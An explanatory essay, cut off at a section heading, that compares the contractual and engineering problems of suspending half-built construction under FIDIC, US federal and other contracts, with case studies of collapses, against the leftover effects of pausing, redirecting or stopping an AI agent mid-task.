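# Suspending half-finished construction and making it safe, compared with stopping an AI agent mid-task

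## What it means to stop work part-way

Suspending construction means halting all or part of the work while the contract stays in force and a restart remains possible. Construction contracts carry detailed rules for suspension because a half-finished structure can be more dangerous, and can cost more, than one never started. Somebody has to secure it, keep it from deteriorating, and pay for idle workers and machines. Stopping an AI agent part-way raises a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through a program to reach a goal, and stopping it does not undo the changes it has made to records or recall the messages it has sent.

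### Who gives the order

The two parties to a construction contract are the owner, who commissions and pays for the work, and the contractor, who carries it out. Many contracts call the owner the employer or the client. On a large project, the owner seldom directs the contractor in person. A professional named in the contract does this instead, and their title varies between families of contracts.

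Under the *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017) of the International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC), the owner appoints an Engineer, and the contractor takes instructions only from the Engineer or the Engineer's delegates. The contract treats the Engineer as acting for the owner, except in settling claims between owner and contractor, when the Engineer must be neutral. Baker and Lavers (2020), in *Introduction to the FIDIC Suite of Contracts*, call this a dual role and remark that lawyers in common-law countries find it normal, while those in civil-law countries sometimes distrust it. An instruction to stop work is the owner's decision, which the Engineer delivers.

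The contractor has to obey the Engineer's instructions, with one exception. A contractor who thinks an instruction breaks the law, is technically impossible or will make the works less safe must tell the Engineer immediately, with reasons, before starting on it. If the Engineer does not answer within seven days, the instruction lapses.

All this comes from a standard form contract, a set of terms that a professional body or a government writes once for use on many projects. FIDIC, founded in 1913, issued its first form in 1957 by putting its own name on a British one, with its publishers' permission. The "Red Book", for buildings that the owner designs, is FIDIC's most widely used form, and the World Bank has agreed to use FIDIC forms on the projects it finances. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) publishes forms for building work in the United States, under which an architect administers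 the contract. The NEC forms, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, give the equivalent job to a project manager.

Like other standard forms, the Red Book has a fixed part, the general conditions, which users may not alter without FIDIC's licence. Terms specific to one project go into the particular conditions, which prevail where the two conflict, so the printed form alone does not settle what happens on a given site. In Principle's *Suspension and resumption of work under FIDIC contract terms* reports that public owners in Poland often use the particular conditions to delete the contractor's right to recover its costs. FIDIC has tried to discourage this with a list of "Golden Principles", one of which is that the particular conditions must not shift the balance of risk, but the list has no legal force. The terms also depend on the edition. Baker and Lavers observed in 2020 that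 most projects still used the 1999 edition, and FIDIC (2022) has since issued a third set of amendments to the 2017 edition.

The US government buys construction under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies the wording of contract clauses and rules for when to use them. FAR *Subpart 42.13* requires the contracting officer, a government official with authority to sign and administer the contract, to put a suspension clause into every fixed-price construction contract. Under that clause, FAR *52.242-14 Suspension of Work*, the officer can halt work by written order.

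The FAR rules described here are the codified ones, but a rewrite of the whole FAR began in 2025, so anyone looking them up should check the date of the text. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted interim replacement texts, and by September 2026 the government had opened eight of the 12 rulemakings that are to make the changes permanent, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* has required defence contracting officers to use a revised Part 42 in place of the codified one since 16 March 2026.

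### Five ways that building work stops

From the pavement, a silent site looks the same whatever the reason for the silence. In law there are at least five different situations.

In a suspension, someone with authority under the contract orders work to stop, but the contract stays in force. For example, an owner whose loan is delayed may have the Engineer instruct the contractor to stop work on the upper floors. The contractor remains responsible for the site and must be ready to resume work.

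Termination ends the duty to carry out the remaining work. For example, an owner who no longer wants a hotel ends the contract under a clause that does not require the contractor to be at fault, and pays for the work done so far. Pinsent Masons' *Termination and suspension of construction contracts* notes that English law allows this "for convenience" only where the contract expressly provides for it, whereas French law gives the owner the right by statute unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a stop-work order temporarily halts work on a supply, research or service contract, generally when the government has not yet reached a decision. Officials may not use one in place of a termination notice once they have decided to terminate. Before the order expires, the contracting officer must end the contract, cancel the order or get the contractor's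 agreement to extend it.

A delay is lost time that nobody ordered, as when steelworkers wait six weeks for a contracting officer to approve a drawing. The FAR has a separate clause for government-caused delay on certain supply contracts, and under Subpart 42.13 officials may not use that clause to order a halt. The distinction is less clear in federal construction, where the suspension clause covers both an officer's order and an officer's failure to act in time, if the interruption lasts unreasonably long.

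A contractor abandons a site when it leaves without any right to do so, for example by removing its crew and cranes during a payment dispute and not coming back. Pinsent Masons lists abandonment among the extreme breaches that usually entitle an owner in England to treat the contract as ended and sue for damages. English courts have consistently refused to recognise a general right to suspend construction work, so a contractor that wants to stop on its own initiative needs a right under the contract or a statute.

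Finally, a public authority can close a site whatever the owner and contractor want, as when an inspector halts a building that is rising higher than its permit allows. Polish law distinguishes this from a suspension. As In Principle explains, an Engineer's instruction to suspend does not count as an official halt, and under the building code construction continues even while nobody is working. The construction supervisor must still keep the site records, shut out trespassers and secure the site.

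A stoppage can move from one of these categories to another. During the second wave of COVID-19 lockdowns, the law firm HFW collected the standard contract terms that allow termination after a long halt. Under the NEC's fourth edition, if the project manager has stopped all work or any substantial part of it for 13 weeks and neither party is at fault, either party may end the contract. The category determines who has to look after the site and who pays for that, but it doesn't change the load on a half-built wall.

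### What an AI agent is, and three ways to interrupt one

An AI agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model is the product of training, and it generates text in response to the text it is given. It cannot alter a file or send an email on its own. The harness is an ordinary program that sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations such as "open this web page", "update this record" or "send this text message". When the model's output contains a request for one of these operations, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, the harness reaches a limit, or a person intervenes.

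*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran six models in the same harness, with the same tools and the same cap on the number of actions. The models worked on 165 tasks across copies of several kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, a shop and the shop's back office. Their clicks and keystrokes made lasting changes to those sites. The websites, databases and phone networks on which an agent acts are outside the harness, so switching the harness off prevents new actions but does not undo earlier ones. Leftover effects are whatever an interrupted agent has changed, started or promised that persists after it stops.

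Pausing an agent, one of three ways people can interrupt it, means holding its loop between steps and keeping the record of its work so that it can continue later. This is the closest equivalent to suspending construction, but it stops only the agent, so a job the agent has scheduled on another machine will still run on time.

Redirecting an agent means changing its instructions while it continues working. The construction counterpart is a variation, FIDIC's term for a change to the works that the Engineer instructs, which doesn't require work to stop. Zou and colleagues divided redirections into additions (the user adds a requirement), revisions (the user corrects a mistake in the request) and retractions (the user drops a requirement). In each test, they let the agent run on the initial request, replayed that run to a set point, by default 60% of the way through, then inserted the user's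 new message and let the agent continue. With additions, the agent using Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions. The other two Claude models reached 44% and 38%, and the three open-weight models reached between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and further actions after that helped little.

All six models date from 2025, so the percentages will not hold for current ones. The design of the test is a more lasting limit. The researchers chose interruptions that left the agent's earlier progress valid. They measured whether the agent reached the final goal and how many actions and how much text that took, but not what lasting effects a wrong turn had on the websites. If a user asks for a different hotel after the agent has paid for the first one, someone also has to deal with that payment.

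Stopping an agent permanently means ending its run with no intention of resuming it. The harness makes no more calls to the model. This resembles terminating a construction contract, but one large difference is that a contractor can still answer questions afterwards, while there may be no running agent left to ask.

### A basement pit and a clinic's appointments

Two invented cases serve to compare the fields.

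In the first case, a contractor is digging a basement beside a street, and supports hold back the earth on every side of the pit. The supports are temporary works in FIDIC's sense, meaning that the contractor needs them on site in order to build but they form no part of the finished building. Their designer intended them to carry the load for a limited time, until the permanent basement walls and floors could take over. The pit has reached its full depth and none of the permanent basement exists when the Engineer instructs the contractor to suspend all work. The instruction gives a cause and a starting date, but nobody knows when work will resume.

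The second case is a clinic changing its booking software. An AI agent is moving 1,000 appointments from the old system to the new one, and a manager stops it after 412. By then it has also sent patients 150 text messages, locked the old system against new bookings and scheduled that system to switch off at midnight. The stop works as intended, and the harness executes no further tool calls. But 588 appointments remain in the old system, which is still scheduled to switch off at midnight.

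Neither the Engineer nor the manager was wrong to stop the work, and each may have an excellent reason. But neither has stopped at a safe stopping point, a stage at which people can leave the work for a stated time without danger or serious loss. Someone therefore has to make the pit safe, which means doing the limited work needed to keep something unfinished from harming anyone or deteriorating while it is stopped. The clinic's systems need to reach a safe state, in which they cause no further harm and staff can inspect, resume or abandon the job. Both cases require further work after the order to stop, before everyone can leave.

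## The owner's right to suspend work

The contractor digging the basement pit has to stop when the Engineer orders a suspension, because the contract gives the Engineer that power. Without a clause granting it, an owner who halts the work generally risks breaking the contract.

### Halting the work without a clause

An owner who signs a construction contract agrees to let the contractor build and to pay for the result. The English rule against a general right to suspend work applies to owners as well as contractors. Glover, in *Exercising the right to suspend*, finds no such right in the common law, the law judges have developed through their decisions.

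It is less clear how serious the owner's breach would be. Gould, in *Suspension and Termination*, lists "ordering the contractor to stop work" as an example of a repudiatory breach, one so serious that the other party may treat the contract as over and claim damages. The same list also includes suspending the works, but with the comment "not usually, but depends on the terms of the contract". The two entries are consistent if the serious breach is an order to stop that the contract doesn't authorise, or that leaves no prospect of a restart. They don't settle how a court would treat an unauthorised halt of two weeks.

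This uncertainty is awkward for the contractor too, which has to choose between accepting the repudiation, which ends the contract, and insisting that the owner let it finish. If the contractor leaves the site and a court later decides that the owner's order wasn't serious enough to count as repudiation, the contractor has broken the contract and the owner can claim damages. Gould warns against this mistake.

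Other legal systems leave similar gaps. In Principle explains that Polish law does not deal with suspension directly, but the parties can agree on a clause covering it. Glover notes that the United Arab Emirates' Civil Code does not recognise suspension either, although it lets one party refuse to perform while the other is not performing. According to Gould, Middle Eastern civil codes have no doctrine of repudiation, and a construction contract in the Emirates ends only through completion, mutual consent or a court order.

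Owners often have good reasons to pause work, such as a late loan, a design flaw or asbestos behind a wall. An express suspension clause lets them do so without breaching the contract. In return, the contractor usually gets more time, reimbursement for some of its costs and, under some contract forms, the right to terminate if the suspension lasts too long.

### The US federal clause

Paragraph (a) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's suspension clause, FAR 52.242-14 (April 1984), lets the contracting officer halt, delay or interrupt all or part of the job by written order. The suspension lasts for as long as the officer thinks appropriate "for the convenience of the Government". The officer doesn't have to give a reason, and the contractor need not have done anything wrong.

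An order to resume work may also need to be in writing. Cohen Seglias' *Suspension of Work* describes the B.D. Collins Construction case, in which the government halted work because of a toxic waste spill and later told the contractor orally to go ahead. The contractor waited for a written order. The government argued that it owed compensation for only three weeks, since the contractor could have returned to work after the oral instruction. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defence contracts, allowed the claim for the whole month. The contract required a written notice to proceed, so the contractor would have been resuming at its own risk if it had relied on the oral one.

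Paragraph (b) deals with suspensions that last too long. Once the work has stopped for an unreasonable time, the government has to raise the contract price to cover the contractor's extra costs, though not its profit. The paragraph doesn't cancel the order or oblige the officer to restart the work. The contractor has no claim under this clause for a reasonable period of suspension. If a suspension lasts 90 days and 30 would have been reasonable, the clause as worded covers the extra costs of the other 60.

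Neither the clause nor the FAR policy behind it, *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, defines "reasonable" or gives a number of days. A ten-day halt to examine an unexpected gas pipe would probably be reasonable, but a six-month wait for a decision that takes a week probably would not. Most suspensions fall between these, so the parties may not know who pays until they settle the claim. The clause also gives the contractor no right to end the contract, however long the suspension lasts.

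Paragraph (b) contains two exclusions. First, the government owes nothing to the extent that some other cause, including the contractor's own fault, would have stopped the work anyway. If an officer suspends work for 60 days to change the design, and a flood would have kept everyone off the site for 40 of those days, the contractor can claim for at most the remaining 20 days, and only if the officer's suspension was unreasonably long. The second exclusion applies where another term of the contract provides for an adjustment or rules one out, which prevents a contractor from collecting twice for the same delay or using this clause to get around a refusal elsewhere.

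Paragraph (c) sets deadlines. If the officer has stopped the work without a suspension order, for example by failing to make a decision, the contractor cannot recover costs from more than 20 days before it notified the officer in writing. If an officer fails to act on a drawing from 1 March and the contractor first gives written notice on 30 April, the contractor cannot recover costs from before 10 April. This limit does not apply when the officer ordered the suspension, presumably because the officer already knows about it. In either case, the contractor must claim a stated amount in writing as soon as practicable after the work restarts, and no later than the final payment.

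The rewrite of the FAR that began in 2025 has moved the rules on suspension from Subpart 42.13 to Subpart 42.10 without changing much. Old citations to Subpart 42.13 now lead to rules on pricing rate agreements. The two sentences on suspending construction are unchanged, and contracting officers must still put clause 52.242-14 into fixed-price construction contracts.

The rewritten text also allows officers to reduce "the 90-day period in the clause", which is puzzling because the codified suspension clause has no such period. The stop-work clause has one, and the same sentence appears in the rewritten paragraph about that clause, so a drafter may have copied it into the wrong place. If the government has instead added a 90-day limit to the suspension clause, that would be a substantial change. Agencies have already awarded contracts on rewritten terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR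 and DFARS Overhaul*. The Department of Commerce (2025) issued the new language for Parts 1 to 53 to its contracting officers and postponed the start date from December to 15 January 2026. A contractor should therefore check the clause in its own contract rather than rely on the codified version.

### Stop-work orders

For supplies, services and research, the government uses a stop-work order, which has much tighter rules. Under the FAR's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, the contracting officer can halt work for 90 days after delivering the order, and for longer only if the contractor agrees. The officer may write a shorter period into the clause. The contractor must take all reasonable steps to keep costs down during the stoppage.

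An official senior to the contracting officer must approve an order to stop work. The order should describe the work to be stopped and include instructions for the contractor on subcontracts and further orders for materials. The contracting officer should then discuss it promptly with the contractor and amend it if necessary.

The codified construction clause has none of these safeguards. A government that halts a contract for uniforms must decide what to do within 90 days unless the supplier agrees to wait, but it has no deadline when it halts work on a half-built aircraft hangar. In construction, the main pressure on the officer to decide is the contractor's claim, which grows once the delay becomes unreasonable.

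### FIDIC's 84 days

Under clause 8.9 of FIDIC's 2017 Red Book, the Engineer may at any time instruct the contractor to suspend part or all of the works, and the contractor must protect them during the suspension. The instruction must state the date and cause of the suspension. Under the 1999 edition, according to *In Principle*, the Engineer did not have to give a reason.

The contractor's rights in a suspension depend on the cause. For example, if the Engineer stops the concrete work because the contractor's concrete keeps failing its strength tests, the contractor is responsible and gets no extra time or money. It also loses the right to withdraw from the work after a long suspension.

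The form doesn't limit the length or number of suspensions the Engineer may order, and the Engineer doesn't have to say how long one will last. The Engineer also doesn't have to give advance warning of a restart, so the contractor needs to keep people and machines ready to return. In Principle reports that construction companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange routinely tell investors when an owner suspends one of their projects.

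Under Clause 8.12, the contractor must ask for relief from a prolonged suspension. Suppose the Engineer suspends all work on the basement pit from 1 March. From 25 May, when the suspension has lasted more than 84 days, the contractor may request permission to proceed. If the Engineer receives the request that day and has not ordered a restart by 22 June, 28 days later, the contractor can agree to a further suspension and negotiate time and money for the whole period. Alternatively, it can send another notice and treat the suspended work as no longer part of the contract, which also ends its duty to protect that work. Because this suspension covers the whole of the works, the contractor may also give notice to terminate the contract.

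In Principle adds the 84 and 28 days and concludes that a contractor can expect to face a suspension of at most 112 days under the standard terms. This is a little too reassuring, because 112 days is the earliest point at which the contractor can get out. The suspension doesn't end by itself, so it continues if the contractor never sends the request or sends it a month late. The 84-day period is also the same for every project, whether the unfinished work is a fence or a deep pit held open by temporary supports.

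The Engineer's power extends only to the contractor. Subcontractors do much of the work on a large site, but their contracts are with the main contractor, not the owner. *In Principle* therefore advises main contractors to include an equivalent right to suspend in their subcontracts. Otherwise subcontractors who are ready and willing to work may claim their fees while the site is closed.

The American and British forms give the owner much the same power. Section 14.3 of the American Institute of Architects' general conditions, A201, lets the owner suspend work in writing, without cause and for as long as it chooses. Under clause 34.1 of the NEC's fourth edition, the project manager may instruct the contractor to stop work or not to start it, and must later either let the work go ahead or remove it from the contract. Clause 34.1 sets no deadline for that decision, so the pressure to decide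 comes from the right to end the contract after 13 weeks.

### When the contractor may stop

An owner can suspend work even if no one has done anything wrong, but a contractor can generally do so only if the owner has defaulted, and has to give a warning first.

In the United Kingdom, section 112 of the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives contractors a right to suspend work when an owner fails to pay. Glover summarises how it works. The right arises if the owner has neither paid a sum by the final date for payment nor given effective notice that it is withholding the money. The contractor must give at least seven days' notice, stating its grounds, before suspending work. It can suspend all or part of its work, and can recover reasonable costs and the lost time. The right ends when the owner pays in full, and the contract cannot exclude it.

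FIDIC's version, clause 16.1, covers more situations but requires longer notice. The contractor may stop or slow work if the Engineer does not certify a payment on time, or if the owner does not pay or does not show that it has the money to pay. The 2017 edition adds cases in which the owner ignores a ruling by the Engineer or by the project's dispute board. The contractor must give 21 days' written notice that identifies the clause it is relying on. Once the owner corrects the default, the contractor must resume work as soon as reasonably possible. Glover points out that the notice period may cause cash-flow problems, because the contractor has to keep working without the money it is owed. Since the parties cannot exclude section 112, an unpaid contractor on a FIDIC project in England could presumably suspend work on seven days' notice instead.

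A 2022 South African case shows how important the notice can be. The municipality of Ndlambe had hired QFS to build two water treatment plants under a FIDIC contract for design, construction and operation, which has its own version of clause 16.1. The municipality's representative certified a payment due on 29 August, but the municipality did not pay it in full. QFS wrote on 9 September that the payment was 11 days overdue, and wrote again on 26 September before suspending the works. The municipality argued that QFS had not given proper notice and was itself in breach.

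The court found that the letter of 9 September counted as notice and that the 21 days ran from then until 30 September. The judge read the letters together and had no doubt that the municipality would have understood them. He said the clause is meant to let a contractor press for payment without terminating the contract or unlawfully refusing to work. QFS won, but the municipality had no real defence on the payment because its own representative had certified the sum. A contractor whose bill was in dispute would have been in a weaker position.

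### A decision that never comes

Under a US federal contract, work can count as suspended when it runs out because the owner hasn't approved a drawing, even if the owner never ordered a stop. Paragraph (b) of the clause covers the officer's failure to act within the time stated in the contract or, if it states none, within a reasonable time.

Cohen Seglias describes a case of this kind, M.E. Brown. Brown won a contract to renovate a parachute drying tower at Patrick Air Force Base, and an inspection then found asbestos. The government's engineers told him to stand by until the government had changed the contract, and when he kept asking the contracting officer, he was told to wait. Nobody issued a written suspension order, and the government terminated the contract in December 1988. The Armed Services Board held that this was a "constructive suspension" with the same consequences as an ordered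 one, and that Brown was entitled to whatever standby costs he could prove. Brown had told the government that his costs were mounting, which the 20-day rule in paragraph (c) also requires of a contractor in his position.

The same silence has a weaker effect under FIDIC. Clause 8.9 requires an instruction, so an owner who only delays has not suspended the work, and the 84 days in clause 8.12 never start to run. The contractor can claim extra time under clause 8.5, which covers delay that the owner causes, but payment is less certain. Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) summarised FIDIC's guidance on the COVID-19 pandemic, which covers the case where an owner's staff work from home and take decisions slowly. The provisions that apply in that case mention extra time but not payment, so the contractor would have to find a right to compensation elsewhere in the contract or in the law. An owner who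 wants a pause may therefore pay less by delaying than by ordering a suspension.

### Pauses that never reach 84 days

Suppose the Engineer stops the works three times for 80 days each, with two weeks of work between suspensions. The site has been idle for 240 days out of 268, but no single suspension has lasted more than 84. Clause 8.12 applies when "the suspension" has continued for that long, so on its wording the contractor never gains the right to leave. The contractor can still claim time for each suspension it did not cause, and costs too unless the particular conditions have removed that right.

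The 1999 edition of FIDIC's Red Book, which Gould reproduces, lets either party terminate if an event beyond its control prevents substantially all the work for 84 days in a row, or for several periods that total more than 140 days. Its suspension clause sets no limit on the total length of separate suspensions. Under the American Institute of Architects' A201, by contrast, a contractor can terminate if the owner's repeated suspensions of the entire work add up to more than 120 days in any 365, or to more than the whole time scheduled for the job, whichever is less. Parties using the Red Book could write a similar limit into their particular conditions.

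The US federal clause sets no fixed time limit that an owner could stay under. The test is whether the work has stopped for an unreasonable time, and a contractor could argue that a series of short halts together meets it. Even if that argument succeeds, the contractor gets only a price adjustment and still cannot end the contract.

### A public authority closes the site

FIDIC's suspension clauses do not apply when a building inspector or a health ministry closes a site, because neither the owner nor the Engineer ordered the suspension. Clause 8.6 instead gives the contractor more time if it diligently followed the authority's procedures and could not have foreseen the disruption. A contractor who caused the closure by ignoring its permit would not qualify.

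Different clauses apply to a closure that affects everyone, such as a lockdown. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, FIDIC's guidance refers contractors to the change-in-law provisions and, where a ban makes work impossible, to those on exceptional events beyond the parties' control. Contractors are more likely to recover money under the change-in-law provisions. But if the Engineer suspends the works as a precaution, the contractor can claim the ordinary remedies for an owner's suspension, including costs. An owner who expects a closure therefore has a financial reason to wait for the authority to act, even if stopping earlier would leave more time to secure the site.

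The US federal clause compensates contractors only for what the contracting officer does or fails to do, so a contractor has no claim under it when a city inspector closes the site. If the officer had already suspended the work, the clause's exclusion for other causes prevents the contractor from claiming for the days when the closure would have stopped work anyway.

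## Why a half-built structure cannot simply be left

After a building site closes, earth, groundwater, wind and rain still act on the unfinished structure. A finished building withstands these loads because its parts support each other. For example, floors brace the frame, and slabs keep the basement walls apart. Until those parts are in place, the structure depends on temporary works, such as props and shoring, or on the crew taking the next step soon, to stay stable. *Temporary Works*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also applies the term to permanent parts that builders use for a temporary purpose, such as a new floor slab that carries a crane.

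### How unfinished work deteriorates

Some damage begins within hours. If a crew stops pouring a concrete wall halfway up and comes back the next day, the new concrete does not merge with the old. This leaves a plane of weakness, called a cold joint, through which water can leak. Engineers avoid this by planning joints where the forces are low, with reinforcing steel running across them. If an order to stop arrives mid-pour, the crew should normally continue to the next planned joint.

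A tunnel crew has a similar problem at the face, the exposed ground where it is digging. Newly dug ground stands without support for a limited period, from minutes in loose wet soil to years in sound rock. The crew uses that period to put in rock bolts, steel ribs or sprayed concrete. If it leaves before then, the roof can loosen and fall in. Before a pause, the crew therefore has to support the last stretch it dug and, in weak ground, seal the face.

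A steel frame without bracing can carry weight straight down, but a push from the side makes it lean, like a bookcase without a back. A brick wall is also vulnerable to sideways force until a floor or roof holds its top. Temporary braces that are adequate for a calm week may not be for a winter. *Safeguard temporary works during suspensions*, advice to customers from the British equipment supplier Mabey Hire, warns that a longer closure exposes props and braces to more cycles of wind and temperature change. The company advises checking that bolts and pins have not come loose.

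The supports in an excavation can have a time limit that isn't visible on site. Digging a pit in clay removes weight from the surrounding soil, which temporarily lowers the water pressure inside the clay and keeps it firm. Over the following weeks or months, water seeps back, and the clay softens and presses harder on the supports. Designers commonly rely on the early strength because it allows lighter and cheaper supports, according to Groundforce Shorco's *Advice on the safeguarding excavations during closure of sites* (2020). The company, a shoring supplier, wrote it when COVID-19 was closing sites and pits risked staying open far longer than planned.

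A simplified calculation shows how the pressure on a pit's supports can grow over time. The example pit is 8 metres deep, in clay that weighs 20 kilonewtons (kN) per cubic metre, with groundwater 2 metres below the street. A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. In the short term, the pressure on the supports is the weight of the soil above minus twice the clay's strength. If that strength is 40 kN per square metre, the pressure is 20 × 8 − 2 × 40 = 80 kN per square metre at the bottom of the pit and zero halfway down. In the long term, the supports carry the full water pressure plus about 0.4 times the soil's weight after the water pressure is subtracted. The pressure is then 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 kN per square metre at the bottom and 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 halfway down. Designers add safety margins, so the supports would not necessarily fail, but the extra pressure reduces the margin.

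Groundwater can also lift an empty basement, which is a watertight box that the water pushes upwards as it does a ship. If the underside of the floor is 6 metres below the water level, the upward pressure is 60 kN per square metre. A concrete floor one metre thick weighs about 25 kN per square metre, and the walls and upper basement floors might add another 20. Until the building above supplies the remaining 15 kN, the crew usually has to keep pumping to keep the water level down. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *COVID-19*, guidance on reopening closed sites, warns that a power shutdown may have affected pumping and that saturated soil may be pressing harder on shoring.

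Rain also destabilizes loose excavated soil, or spoil, because water enters it easily, makes it heavier and weakens it. In July 2026 a slope collapse at a tunnel site in Wayanad, in the Indian state of Kerala, killed eight people, and Mongabay India's *Tunnel landslide raises fresh questions over mountain development* (2026) reports that spoil added to its force. Work was under way at the time, so the collapse is evidence of the danger of wet spoil rather than of pausing construction.

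Corrosion damages a half-built structure slowly. Builders leave steel bars sticking out of a finished section to connect it to the next one, and these bars have no concrete around them to protect them from rust. A thin film of rust does little harm, but after many months in the open, especially near the sea, the bars can lose so much metal that they have to be replaced. Coating them with cement slurry slows the rusting.

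### A girder left for three days

On the night of 11 May 2004, a crew closed Interstate 70 at Golden, Colorado, to put up two steel girders for a wider bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Brief* describes the plan. The crew would fix the first girder to the existing bridge for a few hours, set the second beside it, and then join the two with cross-braces. But the workers lacked the right tools to remove the shipping bolts, and they lifted one section the wrong way round. After correcting this, they had time to put up only one girder before the road reopened. They fastened it to the old bridge with five steel braces and left at about 5:30 in the morning. They intended to return that night, but the contractors postponed the work for more than three days.

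On the morning of 15 May, the 62-metre girder twisted and sagged into traffic, killing a couple and their two-year-old daughter in their car.

The interruption contributed to the collapse, but so did bad workmanship. The bolts holding the braces to the bridge sat in holes that were too wide and, in all but one case, too shallow. Over three days, wind, temperature changes and vibration weakened their grip. The NTSB judged the bracing inadequate "in the short or long term", so it might have failed even on the first night. But CBS News reported that, according to an NTSB investigator, bad weather had kept the crew from installing a second girder that would have helped support the first. In its formal finding, the NTSB blamed insufficient planning by the subcontractor, the main contractor and the state transport department, none of which had planned for a night on which only one girder went up.

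The state's project manager told investigators that the road could have stayed closed longer that morning, or the cranes could have kept hold of the girder, if anyone had thought it unsafe. A supervisor inspected the girder on the first evening and found nothing wrong, but nobody checked it regularly after that. A passing traveller's photograph from 13 May shows it already leaning about five degrees. A driver called the emergency number 75 minutes before the collapse, but the dispatcher thought the call was about a damaged sign.

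### A hillside left for seven years

On 18 June 1972, after days of heavy rain, about 50,000 tons of hillside slid down from Po Shan Road in Hong Kong, demolished a block of flats and killed 67 people. *Final Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Rainstorm Disasters 1972* (Yang, Mackey and Cumine, 2008), a reissue of the official report of November 1972, attributes the landslide partly to a building site cut into the slope.

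The site's owner had the hillside cut back in 1963 to make room for flats, but the flats were not built and the cut stood for more than seven years without adequate support. In May 1971 a new contractor started work and stopped within weeks. It wrote to the owner that working on an 80-degree slope of decomposed rock was dangerous. In August, after a typhoon, government officers found a large slip in the cut. Construction then seems to have stopped for five or six months, although a newly appointed architect told officials in November that the slope was in "a very critical condition". In spring 1972 workers began driving steel sheets into the ground and digging a trench for a retaining wall. They had only just started on the wall's foundation when the June rains came.

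The commissioners attributed the slide jointly to the slope and its soil, the exceptional rain and the deep cut. They concluded that without any one of these, the slide might not have happened or might have been less disastrous. They said that leaving the cut unsupported and almost unmaintained for so long was "courting disaster". J. J. Schoustra, an American consulting engineer whose report a firm of solicitors had requested, instead blamed digging from before 1961 and argued that later work on the site had contributed nothing. The commissioners preferred the account of A. J. Vail, who had reported to the government's public works director, and the two other experts they consulted did not significantly disagree with Vail. On the commissioners' findings, the long interruption contributed to the deaths. The contractor's withdrawal in 1971 protected its own workers but did not strengthen the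 slope.

Investigators study pauses that end in a collapse, not those that end without incident, so these two cases show how a pause can become dangerous but not how often it does.

### The basement pit, before and after the slabs

An engineer who declares a safe stopping point should be able to say how long the work can be left and under what conditions. For the girder at Golden, the limit would have been hours, with the road closed or the cranes still attached.

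Suppose the designer of the basement pit expected the permanent structure to take over from the temporary supports within 12 weeks of the crew reaching full depth. The Engineer orders the suspension at the end of week 7, before the crew has built any of the basement. The pit can stay open for five more weeks on the original design if the supports are sound, the pumps keep running and a competent person inspects the pit, including after heavy rain. If the pause will last longer, the designer has to check the supports against the clay's long-term strength. Possible remedies listed by Groundforce Shorco include partly refilling the pit, banking soil against the sides, adding props and keeping people out of nearby areas.

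The five-week limit is specific to this invented pit, because the period depends on the soil and the design. By the end of FIDIC's 84 days, the pit's supports would be seven weeks past their planned life.

Now suppose the order arrives after the concrete basement walls and floor slabs have gained their strength and the crew has removed the temporary supports. The walls and slabs are designed to hold back the earth for the life of the building, so earth pressure no longer sets a deadline. The basement could still float, however. With the weights used earlier, the pumps have to run until more of the building is up, unless the designer provides openings that let groundwater in to relieve the pressure. With that risk under control, the basement could probably stand for a year or more, if someone protects the projecting steel bars, covers the floor openings and inspects the site periodically.

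The worst time to leave is after the crew has removed some of the supports but before the new slabs are strong enough to replace them. If a late loan causes the suspension, the Engineer can avoid this by suspending only part of the works and letting the crew finish the slabs.

### Whether to stop at once

The loads on an unfinished structure continue after work stops, and some of the measures that resist them last only for a limited time or need people to operate them. Stopping can therefore make a site more dangerous, so whoever decides has to compare the risk of leaving the work as it is with the risk of continuing to the next safe stopping point.

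The two fatal disasters would not have happened without poor bracing in one case and a badly cut slope in the other, and well-supported work might have survived the same delays. But the pauses gave the bolts time to loosen and left the slope without a retaining wall through another rainy season. Hong Kong's law at the time made this harder to prevent. The Building Authority could order some dangerous excavations to stop, but it could not order the people responsible to remedy the danger. An amendment to give it that power was still before the legislature when the commissioners reported.

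Sometimes it is still right to stop at once, particularly when continuing would put workers in immediate danger or the next step would add load to something already failing. The Tribune reported that in December 2023 the contractor on the Mehar tunnel in Jammu and Kashmir withdrew all its workers and machines after the side walls began to bulge. The company had dug nearly 400 of the tunnel's 780 metres. Leaving did not strengthen the walls, but nobody would be underneath if they gave way while experts investigated.

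There may also be too little time to reach a safe stopping point. *南宁基坑坍塌事故引起的思考* (Gong, 2019) describes the collapse of a 22-metre-deep pit in Nanning, China. On the evening of 6 June 2019, people noticed the supports moving more and the cracks widening. By noon the next day the supports had moved about 50 centimetres, and on 8 June a section about 60 metres long collapsed. Gong does not mention any interruption to the work. With so little warning, evacuation has to come before repairs.

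The same applies to work meant to make a site safe. On 17 June 1972, the day before the Po Shan Road disaster, Hong Kong's highways officials arranged for a sandbag wall to be built behind a block of flats to absorb an expected landslide. The next morning the wall was far from finished and a landslide seemed likely, so they stopped building it. That afternoon, officials arranged for the police to evacuate the flats at the back of the building.

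## The duty to protect and secure unfinished work

Keeping a half-built structure safe during a pause takes people, equipment and regular attention. The standard contracts give this job to the contractor, who knows the work and usually has a crew nearby, while the owner may have no staff who can operate equipment such as pumps. Safety law also imposes duties, some of them on the owner.

### Protecting the works under FIDIC

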